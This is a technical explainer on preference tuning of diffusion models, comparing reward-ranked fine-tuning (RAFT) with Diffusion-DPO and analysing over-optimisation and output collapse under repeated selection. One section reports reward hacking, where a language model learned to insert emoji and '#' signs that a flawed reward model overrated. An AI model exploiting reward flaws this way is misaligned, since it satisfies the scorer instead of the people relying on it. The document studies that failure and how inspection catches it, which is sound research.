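# Direct preference optimisation and reward-ranked fine-tuning for diffusion models: how they differ and where each fails

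## Diffusion models, preference data and tuning without reinforcement learning

A diffusion model generates an image, a sound clip or a video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released text-to-image models, is a well-known example. Developers first train such a model to imitate a very large collection of captioned material. This falls short of what users want, because a large collection of pictures includes many that are dull, badly framed or loosely captioned, and the model learns to reproduce these flaws. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) note in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that an untuned text-to-image model can make technically plausible pictures that still miss a particular style or the finer points of a long prompt.

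So developers add a second stage, which tunes the model towards outputs that people prefer. For language models, the standard tool in that stage has been reinforcement learning, which is expensive and hard to get right. Two other families of methods are more like ordinary training. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) draws several outputs for a prompt, keeps the one with the best score and trains on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. Research on this kind of tuning focuses heavily on language models. Liu and colleagues counted alignment studies on Google Scholar in January 2026 and found that only 6.5% dealt with diffusion models. Even so, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO, the diffusion version of DPO, to their large base models.

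### How a diffusion model trains and samples

Treat a clean image $x_0$ as a long list of numbers. Draw a second list $\epsilon$ of the same length from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The index $t$ is the noise level. As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 and $\sigma_t$ rises from 0, so the result contains less of the picture and more noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which showed that the approach could produce high-quality images, uses coefficients that satisfy $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$. For example, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, a pixel of value 0.5 and a noise draw of −1 give a noisy value of −0.2.

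The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt $c$, and has to predict the noise that went in. Its training signal is the squared error of that prediction, the denoising loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\big\|^2$$

If the network predicts the noise correctly, the clean image can be recovered. In the example, (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. But many clean images could usually have led to the same noisy one, so the best the network can do is output the average of all the noise patterns that fit. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that at high noise levels this average corresponds to a blurry image, which is why the model cannot go from noise to picture in one step.

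Sampling therefore goes step by step, starting from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampler computes the implied clean image $(x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little fresh noise. The early steps settle the layout and the late ones fill in detail. The original recipe typically takes 1,000 steps, each with its own pass through the network; later solvers need far fewer. Training uses only one noise level and one prediction per example, so a method that reduces to the denoising loss needs much less compute than one that has to run the sampler.

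Many newer generators use flow matching, which *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) introduced. The common version mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and has the network predict the velocity along that line instead of the noise. The velocity is $\epsilon - x_0$, so the loss is

$$L_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2$$

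and the sampler follows the predicted velocity backwards from noise ($t=1$) to image ($t=0$). Papers on flow matching often run the clock the other way, which flips the sign. Lai and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise at one end the two formulations are equivalent and convert into each other. They also correct a common claim: the training lines are straight, but the learned velocity averages over many image-noise pairs, so the path a sample takes need not be.

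Text-to-image samplers commonly add classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out the prompt in a fraction of the examples (typically a tenth), so that one network can predict noise both with the prompt and without it, and the sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a weight $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

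At $w = 1$ this is the plain prompted model; higher weights tie the image more closely to the prompt and usually cost diversity.

### Why the probability of an image is expensive

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for each. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, which can be computed in a single pass through the network. Tuning methods for language models often use this probability, and the original DPO formula is written in terms of it.

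Diffusion models offer no such product. The same finished image could have come out of the denoising chain along any number of noisy paths, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

Nobody can evaluate this directly for a real image model. There is a way round, through a deterministic version of the sampler that maps each image to exactly one noise pattern $x_T$. The log-probability of the image is then the log-probability of that pattern plus a correction for how much the flow has stretched or squeezed the space along the way:

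$$\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\; dt$$

The divergence $\nabla \cdot v_\theta$ is a sum of derivatives, one for each number in the image, and the solver needs it at every step. A tuning method would have to repeat the calculation for each image in each batch, under both the model and a frozen copy of it, and then differentiate through the whole calculation. Lai and colleagues add that gradients can vanish or explode through such a long chain.

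Two quantities that are easier to compute can replace the likelihood $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$. The first is the probability of a single denoising step, which has a short closed formula because each step of the noisy sampler draws from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. The second is the denoising loss, which both RAFT and Diffusion-DPO use. With suitable weights on the noise levels, and up to terms that hardly matter, this loss is an upper bound on $-\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, so an image that the model denoises well is roughly one to which it gives high probability.

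However, the bound holds in only one direction. Lowering it on a good image limits how improbable that image can be, but raising it on a bad image doesn't guarantee that the image becomes less probable, because the true value may not change. This gap in the theory affects methods that also train against bad samples, but not those that train only on good ones.

### Preference pairs and reward models

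A preference pair consists of a prompt $c$ and two outputs, a winner $x^w$ that a judge preferred and a loser $x^l$. The judge may be a person or another model. To get from such verdicts to something trainable, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every output a hidden score $r$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

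If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the score of every output for a prompt doesn't change them.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers fit it to a set of pairs by minimising $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big)$, which widens the gap between the two scores when the model ranks a pair wrongly or scores its members almost equally. For images, developers often use a different score, the similarity between picture and prompt according to CLIP, a joint text-image embedding model. The equivalent for sound is the CLAP score. These embeddings were not trained on human preferences about generated output, so they measure whether the output matches the words and are a weak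 guide to whether people would like it.

The Bradley-Terry model simplifies human preferences, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning for language models, list two ways people violate it. First, preferences can be circular. Someone may prefer picture A to B for its colours, B to C because it fits the prompt, and C to A because the hands look right, and no single score per picture can reproduce those choices. Second, annotators differ from one another, so a reward model trained on their pooled pairwise comparisons learns a blend that may match no one's taste. Identifying the types of annotator requires rankings of three or more outputs, because pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information.

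A reward model is also only a proxy for human judgement, and tuning searches for outputs that it scores highly, including those it scores too highly. As the tuned model moves away from its starting point, the reward score keeps rising, but quality as judged by people rises at first and then falls. This is called over-optimisation.

### Reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual defence is to charge the model for moving. Keep a frozen copy of the model from before tuning, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

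$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c, x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. This objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; \exp\big(r(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

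where $Z(c)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal tuned model is thus the old model, reweighted. Take two images that were equally likely before tuning and whose rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times. Drop the penalty altogether and the optimum is a model that produces the single highest-scoring image for each prompt, over and over. An image the reference model could never make stays impossible at any reward, so on paper this kind of tuning selects among existing abilities and adds none.

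DPO starts from the same solution and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(c,x) = \beta \log \big(p^*(x \mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\big) + \beta \log Z(c)$. The constant $\beta \log Z(c)$ cancels when one compares two outputs for the same prompt, so the model being tuned can serve as its own reward model, and preference pairs suffice to train it. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the penalty only at the optimum, so nothing keeps the model near the reference before it gets there. In their view, this is why DPO overfits more easily than methods that penalise distance from the reference at every update.

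### Online and offline training

Offline training uses a fixed dataset collected before tuning began, perhaps from quite different models. Online training samples new outputs from the model as it changes and scores them during training. Offline data is easy to reuse, but online data reflects the current model's outputs, including its new mistakes.

Raheja and Pochhi present a theorem under which offline contrastive methods such as DPO can find the best model only if their dataset covers everything any candidate model might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best model would produce. This is because an output missing from a fixed dataset contributes no gradient, however good it is, while an online method may generate it during training. The theorem concerns methods that compute probabilities exactly. Diffusion-DPO uses denoising losses instead, so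 the theorem suggests but does not prove that narrow datasets will cause problems for image and audio models. One can also combine the two approaches by repeatedly generating new pairs with the current model and running DPO on them.

### What the policy-gradient route involves

Reinforcement learning optimises the penalised objective directly. For language models the main algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the current model, scores them, raises the probability of those that did well, and clips each update so that no probability moves too far at once. PPO constantly needs fresh samples, and the developer has to keep the tuned model, the reference, the reward model and sometimes a fourth network in memory. Liu and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation and is notoriously hard to tune. Black and colleagues applied the idea to images in *Training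 Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). They treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward is zero until the image is finished. The method doesn't need the probability of the whole image, because each step has its own Gaussian probability, and the gradient of the expected reward is $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\big]$. A second variant reweights old samples so that one batch can be used for several updates, with clipping borrowed from PPO. The drawback of DDPO is that the gradient covers every step of the sampling chain. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used DDPO as a baseline, graphics memory limited this calculation to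 two denoising steps.

### Good samples only, or good against bad

RAFT and Diffusion-DPO avoid that sum over steps. Both take finished outputs, add noise at a random level and compute denoising losses, as in the original training. They differ in which outputs they use and in the sign they give each loss.

RAFT lowers the denoising loss on the samples selected by the reward model and never trains on the rest. Reward-weighted fine-tuning, the soft version, trains on every output with a weight that grows with its reward, so poor samples have little influence, but the model is never trained away from them. Diffusion-DPO lowers the loss on the winner and raises it on the loser, in both cases relative to the reference model, so it uses information that RAFT discards. If the winner and loser share a composition and differ in the hands, much of what they have in common cancels out and the training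 signal comes mainly from the hands. However, half of that signal makes the model worse at denoising the loser. Squared error cannot fall below zero, which limits how far RAFT can lower the loss on a sample, but it has no upper limit, so under Diffusion-DPO the loser's loss can keep growing.

Whether RAFT counts as reinforcement learning depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues say that methods which use a reward model to filter or rank data for ordinary fine-tuning "bypass traditional RL entirely". Yet in every round RAFT samples from its current model, scores the results with a reward function and updates on them. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes DDPO and reward-weighted regression, a close relative of RAFT, as alternating between sampling and updating in the same way. RAFT is reinforcement learning if the term covers learning from rewards on a model's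 own samples, but not if it means policy gradients. In practice, RAFT needs $K$ full sampling runs per prompt in each round and a reward function it can call on every sample, while offline DPO needs neither once the preference pairs have been collected.

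## RAFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5

In April 2023, Dong, Xiong and colleagues named reward-ranked fine-tuning in *RAFT* and proposed it as a simpler replacement for PPO. They tried it on language models and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that normally works at 512 by 512 pixels.

Picking the best of several samples is older than RAFT and needs no training. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it as the simplest way to use a reward model on a finished generator: produce $n$ candidates for a prompt and return the one with the highest reward. The drawback is that the model must generate $n$ pictures for every one it returns. RAFT moves the sampling and selection into training. It fine-tunes the model on the selected pictures, so that a single sample from the fine-tuned model should look more like the best of several from the original.

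### Sample, rank, fine-tune

Training runs in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of $b$ prompts and generate $K$ outputs for each with the current model.
2. Score all of them with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring output for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the $b$ kept outputs, then start again with the updated model.

For a diffusion model, the third step is the ordinary denoising loss on the kept images:

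$$L_{\text{RAFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{best}}_t, t, c) - \epsilon\big\|^2, \qquad x^{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{k \le K}\, r(c, x^{(k)})$$

RAFT uses the reward only to choose $x^{\text{best}}$. No gradient passes through the reward model or the sampler, so the scorer can be any program that returns a number, and the samples can come from another model. Dong and colleagues suggest Midjourney, a commercial image generator, as one source.

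The number of prompts $b$ sets how much data each round supplies, and $K$ sets how selective the round is. Dong and colleagues often express this selectivity as an acceptance ratio $1/K$, so a ratio of 0.05 means keeping one output in twenty. The temperature controls how random the samples are, which matters because the best of $K$ near-identical outputs is little better than the others. Language models apply temperature when choosing each token. Image samplers have no direct equivalent, and their variety comes mostly from the random starting noise and the guidance weight.

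The last setting is optional. It folds the KL penalty into the reward before ranking:

$$\hat r(c, x) = r(c, x) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}$$

RAFT can add a KL penalty to the reward, which lowers an output's score if the current model is much more likely to produce it than the reference model was. The first version of the paper only suggested this as future work. The penalty is hard to apply to diffusion models because it requires the output's probability under both models, and these probabilities are intractable integrals that RAFT otherwise avoids. For Stable Diffusion, Dong and colleagues list the batch size, acceptance ratio, learning rate and number of training iterations per round, but no KL coefficient or temperature.

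Another choice is whether to rank samples across prompts or within each prompt. The April 2023 algorithm pooled a batch of samples from different prompts and kept the top fraction. The later version ranks only within a prompt. Dong and colleagues changed this because their language reward model was trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Ranking across prompts would partly select for prompts with high constants. They still consider ranking across prompts more sample-efficient when scores for different prompts are comparable.

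### What the best of K can gain

A larger $K$ always helps the expected reward of the kept sample, but by less and less. Dong and colleagues give a bound under which the gain over an average sample grows at most with the square root of $\log K$. The derivation is short. Suppose the rewards for a prompt have mean $\mu$, and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any $s > 0$

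$$e^{\,s\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k (r_k - \mu)]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,s \max_k (r_k - \mu)}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,s(r_k - \mu)}\big] \;\le\; K\, e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The middle step replaces the largest of $K$ positive numbers by their sum, which can only be bigger. Taking logarithms, dividing by $s$ and choosing $s = \sqrt{2 \log K}/\sigma$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k r_k\big] \;\le\; \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log K}$$

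If rewards are normally distributed, the true values lie somewhat below this ceiling. The expected highest reward among 8 images is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and among 32 images it is 2.07. Generating four times as many images therefore raises the expected highest reward by 0.65 standard deviations. Raising it by another 0.65 would take about 180 images per prompt.

The gain also scales with $\sigma$, the spread in the scores of the model's own outputs, so no value of $K$ produces a gain when those outputs all score the same.

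Selection also limits how far one round can move the model. Let $F(x)$ be the fraction of the model's outputs that score below $x$. Assuming no ties, best-of-$K$ keeps an output if the other $K-1$ draws all score lower, so the kept samples follow the distribution $K\,F(x)^{K-1}\,p(x \mid c)$, where $p$ is the model at the start of the round. No image can become more than $K$ times as likely, however high its reward. The KL divergence from the old model is $\log K - (K-1)/K$ for any reward function.

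| $K$ | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Upper bound | KL divergence after one ideal round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 2.05 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 2.50 |

So RAFT is regularised even without the penalty term. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) generalises this by proving that rejection sampling, the wider class of methods that generate outputs and discard some by reward, maximises a KL-regularised reward for diffusion models. The divergence is between distributions of finished images, so the regularisation doesn't require computing a likelihood. The paper also reports better text-to-image results than policy-gradient methods.

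The limit on how far fine-tuning moves the model is weaker in practice, for two reasons. The figures in the table are for a model that has learned the best-of-$K$ distribution exactly, whereas real fine-tuning uses a handful of kept images, which the model may memorise. The limit also applies only to a single round, measured from where the previous round ended, so the distance from the original model can keep growing over repeated rounds.

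### The language-model results

Most of the paper concerns language models, and these results are now mainly of historical interest. On a dialogue task with LLaMA-7B, RAFT reached a mean reward of 2.294, against 2.077 for PPO. The two methods scored about the same on diversity, measured by the number of distinct words and word pairs in the answers, so RAFT's higher reward did not come with obviously more repetitive text.

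The first version of the paper compared RAFT with PPO on completing film reviews. It claims that RAFT achieves a better trade-off between reward and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, but its results table lists a reward of 1.03 for PPO and 0.43 for RAFT at the same perplexity. The dialogue task is better evidence for RAFT over PPO in language.

### Restoring 256-pixel images

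The main diffusion experiment uses RAFT to restore Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to generate 256-by-256-pixel images, without using the original training data. Developers first trained Stable Diffusion at that size and later at higher resolution. Version 1.5 has largely lost the ability to work at the smaller size and often produces distorted images. Dong and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill during later training.

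The prompts were the ten labels of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The reward was an aesthetic predictor, a small network that estimates from an image's CLIP embedding how highly people would rate the image. Training ran on Nvidia 3090 graphics cards and used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns small additive corrections to them. The batch size was 10 and the acceptance ratio 0.05, with 100 training iterations per round and a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-6}$. If the batch size counts prompts, as it does in the RAFT algorithm, each round generated 200 images and kept 10.

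On the ten training prompts, the average aesthetic score rose from 4.63 to 6.14. Scores also rose on the labels of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred categories, which Dong and colleagues had not used for training. The second result is more informative because a model that had only memorised a few good pictures of frogs and trucks would be unlikely to improve on other subjects. RAFT therefore seems to have recovered a general ability to generate images at this size. The paper's sample pictures, which Dong and colleagues say they did not cherry-pick, support that reading.

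Dong and colleagues ran DDPO, the policy-gradient method, on the same task. It reached similar scores but took 415 minutes, about fifty times as long as RAFT's 8.4. They attribute the difference to DDPO treating each denoising step as a separate decision, while RAFT treats the finished image as one.

This large saving has a real mechanism behind it, but the comparison covers ten one-word prompts and a fault that the model could already sometimes overcome. Dong and colleagues say that RAFT needs a generator that produces at least one satisfactory sample after many attempts, and that Stable Diffusion 1.5 met this condition. If 5% of a model's samples for a prompt are good, a draw of 20 contains at least one good sample 64% of the time. If only one in a thousand is good, that falls to 2%, and the other 98% of the time RAFT trains on the best of 20 bad samples. For such cases, Dong and colleagues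 propose a warm-up stage of ordinary fine-tuning on expert examples. The fiftyfold saving was measured on a task that suits RAFT, so it may not hold on prompts where good samples are rare.

The scores also don't show exactly what improved, because the aesthetic predictor was both the training target and the evaluation metric. The rise from 4.63 to 6.14 mixes recovered drawing ability with drift towards images that the predictor scores highly. Scoring the untuned model's 512-pixel images of the same subjects would help separate the two. If those images score well below 6.14, part of the gain comes from the drift.

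The main text reports no measure of image diversity, although the language experiments include several. A model that drew the same horse in the same meadow every time could earn a high average score. Neither the aesthetic predictor nor a CLIP comparison with the prompt "horse" would detect the lack of variety, because both score each image separately.

A second, smaller experiment used the normal 512-pixel size and the prompt "monet style cat". The untuned model usually produced a Monet-style picture without a cat. Dong and colleagues used CLIP similarity between picture and prompt as the reward, again with an acceptance ratio of 0.05, and the tuned model included the cat. They illustrate this with sample pictures, so it is best treated as a demonstration, but it does show that the same algorithm can fix a missing object when only the reward is changed. Each round used a batch size of 1 and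 800 iterations. Read the same way as before, this means 800 updates on one kept picture of a cat, which creates an obvious risk of memorisation.

### What the method needs

RAFT needs a list of prompts and a scorer, but no preference pairs collected for the task. The 256-pixel experiment used only ten prompts. More recently, *CRAFT* (2026) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on reward-filtered images and needs only 100 samples.

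However, the scorer itself depends on human labour. The aesthetic predictor was trained on people's ratings of pictures. *DPOK*, a reinforcement-learning method for the same kind of image model, uses ImageReward, a scorer trained on a large set of human assessments of images and their prompts. A developer who tunes a model for a purpose that no existing scorer covers would first have to gather such judgements, and could then also use them as pairs for DPO.

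RAFT's memory requirements are modest because the steps of each round run separately. A developer can load the generator and save its samples, then load the scorer, and then reload the generator for training. PPO can't be split up this way. When Dong and colleagues ran PPO on a language model with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, eight 48-gigabyte graphics cards ran out of memory, so they used a 3-billion-parameter reward model for the comparison. RAFT could have used the larger, more accurate one. Without the KL term, RAFT also doesn't need the frozen reference model that DPO requires.

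RAFT discards nineteen of every twenty pictures it generates. At 50 denoising steps per picture, a common setting, generating 200 pictures takes 10,000 passes through the network. The 100 training iterations that follow, with ten pictures each, take 1,000 forward passes and as many backward ones. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward one, as Dong and colleagues assume in their own estimates, sampling takes about three times as much compute as training. Their argument that RAFT can save compute, because generating takes less than training and RAFT trains on only a fraction of what it generates, therefore seems doubtful for diffusion models. RAFT uses less compute than DDPO because its training step takes so little, and most of the compute it does use goes to generating pictures it discards.

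### Does the scale of the reward matter?

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT is less sensitive than PPO to the scale of the reward because it uses only the ranking. This is mathematically correct and even understated, since any transformation that preserves the order of a prompt's scores leaves the kept sample unchanged. One can double the rewards, take their logarithm (if they are positive) or add a different constant for each prompt. PPO multiplies its gradients by quantities derived from the reward, so its users have to recentre, clip and normalise the scores to keep training stable.

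The RAFT paper also tested the idea by adding random noise to its language model's rewards. In one variant, every answer's reward had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. In others, the rewards for a fifth of the prompts, or a fifth of the individual answers, had a biased error. PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT with $K = 32$ stayed close to its noise-free run.

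To see why, suppose that quality and scoring error are independent and equally variable, so that half of the variance in the scores is noise. The highest-scoring image of 20 is then on average 1.32 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.87 for a perfect scorer. The noise reduces the gain from selection by about 30%, but the selected images are still better than average. Independent errors do relatively little harm to a ranking, though, and the artificial errors in the experiment were roughly independent. A scorer that consistently overrates saturated colours does more harm, because every round then selects for saturation.

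The insensitivity to reward scale also depends on ranking images within one prompt, by one reward, with no KL penalty. With the penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. When images are ranked across prompts, constants that cancel within a prompt determine which prompts enter the training set. When several scorers are summed, the one with the widest range dominates the order. Methods that use more than the ranking must handle scale explicitly. For example, *CRAFT* weights each image by its total reward after subtracting its group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

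Ranking discards how good each picture is and how much better it is than the others. RAFT therefore gives the best of twenty nearly identical pictures, where the choice is mostly noise, the same weight in training as a picture far better than the rest. The best of twenty bad pictures also gets the same weight.

### Can inspection prevent reward hacking?

Dong and colleagues claim that RAFT helps against reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward model, because developers can monitor the filtered samples before the model trains on them. Their evidence is an early language experiment in which the reward model mistakenly gave high scores to answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began inserting both at random. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the diversity of the kept samples fell rapidly. They then cleaned or deleted the affected samples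 without changing the rest of the algorithm.

This advantage is smaller than claimed, because developers can also inspect the samples that PPO or DDPO trains on. RAFT does make it easier to intervene, since removing a bad example from a dataset is simpler than correcting a policy gradient. The developer still has to notice the flaw and describe it. A simple rule can find and delete a stray emoji, but few rules would catch slightly too much contrast or a repeated pose.

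In another experiment, Dong and colleagues trained language models with RAFT and PPO against two small reward models and tracked the score from a larger one, which stood in for the truth. Both methods led to over-optimisation. With the weaker reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak on the larger model's score than PPO, but the score then fell considerably as training continued. The decline was much smaller with the more accurate reward model. They propose early stopping, because the decline typically began when the small model's score levelled off or rose more slowly.

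Repeated selection from a model's own output tends to make the samples more alike. Images should be easier to inspect in one respect, because a person can take in ten kept pictures at a glance, but ten good pictures of horses can each look fine even as the set becomes less varied. Detecting this requires comparing them with the horses from earlier rounds. A diversity statistic on the kept samples revealed the emoji problem, but the main account of the image experiment doesn't include that kind of measurement.

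## Collapse when selection is repeated

Each round of RAFT somewhat narrows the range of a model's outputs, and the limit on how far the model can move resets each round, so the narrowing can accumulate. In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied reward-weighted fine-tuning, the soft version of RAFT. They proved that without regularization, repeated fine-tuning leads the model to produce a single image.

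### How the weights multiply

Their loss is the flow-matching loss with one extra factor, a weight $w(x_0)$ that is never negative and grows with the reward of the image:

$$L_w(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim q,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[w(x_0)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the training images. An image with weight 2 adds as much to this loss as two copies of an image with weight 1. Weighted training therefore has the same target as ordinary training on a collection that contains the better images more often. This is Theorem 1 of the paper, and it gives the learned distribution as

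$$p_{\text{new}}(x_0) = \frac{w(x_0)\,q(x_0)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a fixed dataset, the process ends there. In the online version, which Fan and colleagues prefer because the offline one settles at a lower reward, the model generates its own training images. The output of one round becomes the $q$ of the next, and the weight multiplies in again. Theorem 2 gives the result after $N$ rounds:

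$$p_N(x_0) = \frac{w(x_0)^N\,q(x_0)}{Z_N}$$

Both results assume that the model learns its target perfectly, and Theorem 2 assumes this in every round. The argument relies only on the loss being a weighted average over images, so it also covers the ordinary denoising loss.

Suppose a model draws cats facing left and cats facing right equally often, and the reward model scores left-facing cats slightly higher, so they get a weight of 1.2 against 1.0 for right-facing cats. After one round the split is about 55 to 45, which is hard to notice. After ten rounds the ratio of left to right is $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, a split of about 86 to 14. After twenty rounds the split is about 97 to 3.

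Lemma 1 takes $N$ to infinity. If one image has a higher weight than all others, the ratio of any other image's weight to the highest is below 1, so its $N$-th power goes to zero and all the probability ends up on the best image. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, had already proved a similar result that allows for ties. In their model, a person picks one of $K$ candidates with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the generator retrains on the picks. It converges to the original distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward, so images that tie for first place keep their old proportions. Ties rarely prevent collapse onto a single image in practice, because learned scorers rarely give two images exactly the same score. With weights of 1.01 and 1.00, 500 rounds multiply the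 better image's probability relative to the other's by about 145.

Ferbach and colleagues also showed what drives the improvement. In each round the average of $e^{r}$ rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(e^{r}\big)}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward available. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance in the scores, and in the limit that variance vanishes.

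The most common weight is $w = \exp(\tau r)$, where $\tau$ sets how steeply it rises with the reward. After $N$ rounds, the distribution is proportional to $q(x_0)\exp(N\tau r)$, which is the optimum of reward minus a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/(N\tau)$. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. At $\tau = 0.1$, ten rounds correspond to $\beta = 1$ and a hundred rounds to $\beta = 0.1$, where one extra point of reward makes an image 22,000 times as likely.

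### Hard selection compounds faster

RAFT keeps only the top output for each prompt, so these theorems don't apply to it directly, but its counterpart takes two lines. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a single output for the prompt scores at most $r$. The best of $K$ outputs scores at most $r$ only if all $K$ of them do, which has probability $F(r)^K$. A model that learns the kept outputs perfectly has $F^K$ as its own distribution of rewards, and the next round raises that to the power $K$ again:

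$$F \;\to\; F^{K} \;\to\; F^{K^2} \;\to\; \dots \;\to\; F^{K^N}$$

Three rounds of best-of-8 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-512. Both give the same distribution of images as well as of scores, because selection doesn't change the proportions among images with the same score. The figures below are for normally distributed rewards.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent single round | Expected reward (standard deviations above the original mean) | KL divergence from the original model |
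|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 2 | best of 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| 3 | best of 512 | 3.04 | 5.24 |

In theory, repeating selection is efficient, because three rounds of best-of-8 need 24 samples per prompt instead of 512. But it also makes collapse much faster than under soft weighting, because the exponent grows as $K^N$ instead of $N$. In the earlier cat example, if left-facing cats always score higher, best-of-8 selects a right-facing cat only when all eight samples face right, which happens once in 256 times. One round therefore takes the split from 50:50 to 99.6:0.4, whether the weights are 1.2 and 1.0 or 1.001 and 1.0. Real scores overlap between kinds, which softens this effect, but the size of the preference still matters much less than under soft weighting.

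### What changes in real training

Perfect learning would require infinitely many kept images for each prompt, but RAFT keeps only one per round. A model that exactly fitted the ten images kept in a round of the 256-pixel experiment would immediately collapse to the best of 20 images for each prompt. This doesn't happen because training stops early and the network applies what it learns from one prompt to others, such as from frogs to ships. The table above therefore poorly predicts both the gain in reward and the loss of variety over three real rounds.

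Small samples also reduce variety, independently of the reward. Suppose all outputs score the same, each round keeps $n$ of them at random, and the next model reproduces the mix among those $n$. Any kind missing from the kept set is then lost, and the chance that two outputs are of different kinds is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ per round on average. With $n = 10$, this chance falls to about 12% of its original value after twenty rounds. This collapse can end on a mediocre image, unlike the collapse in Lemma 1, which ends on the best one.

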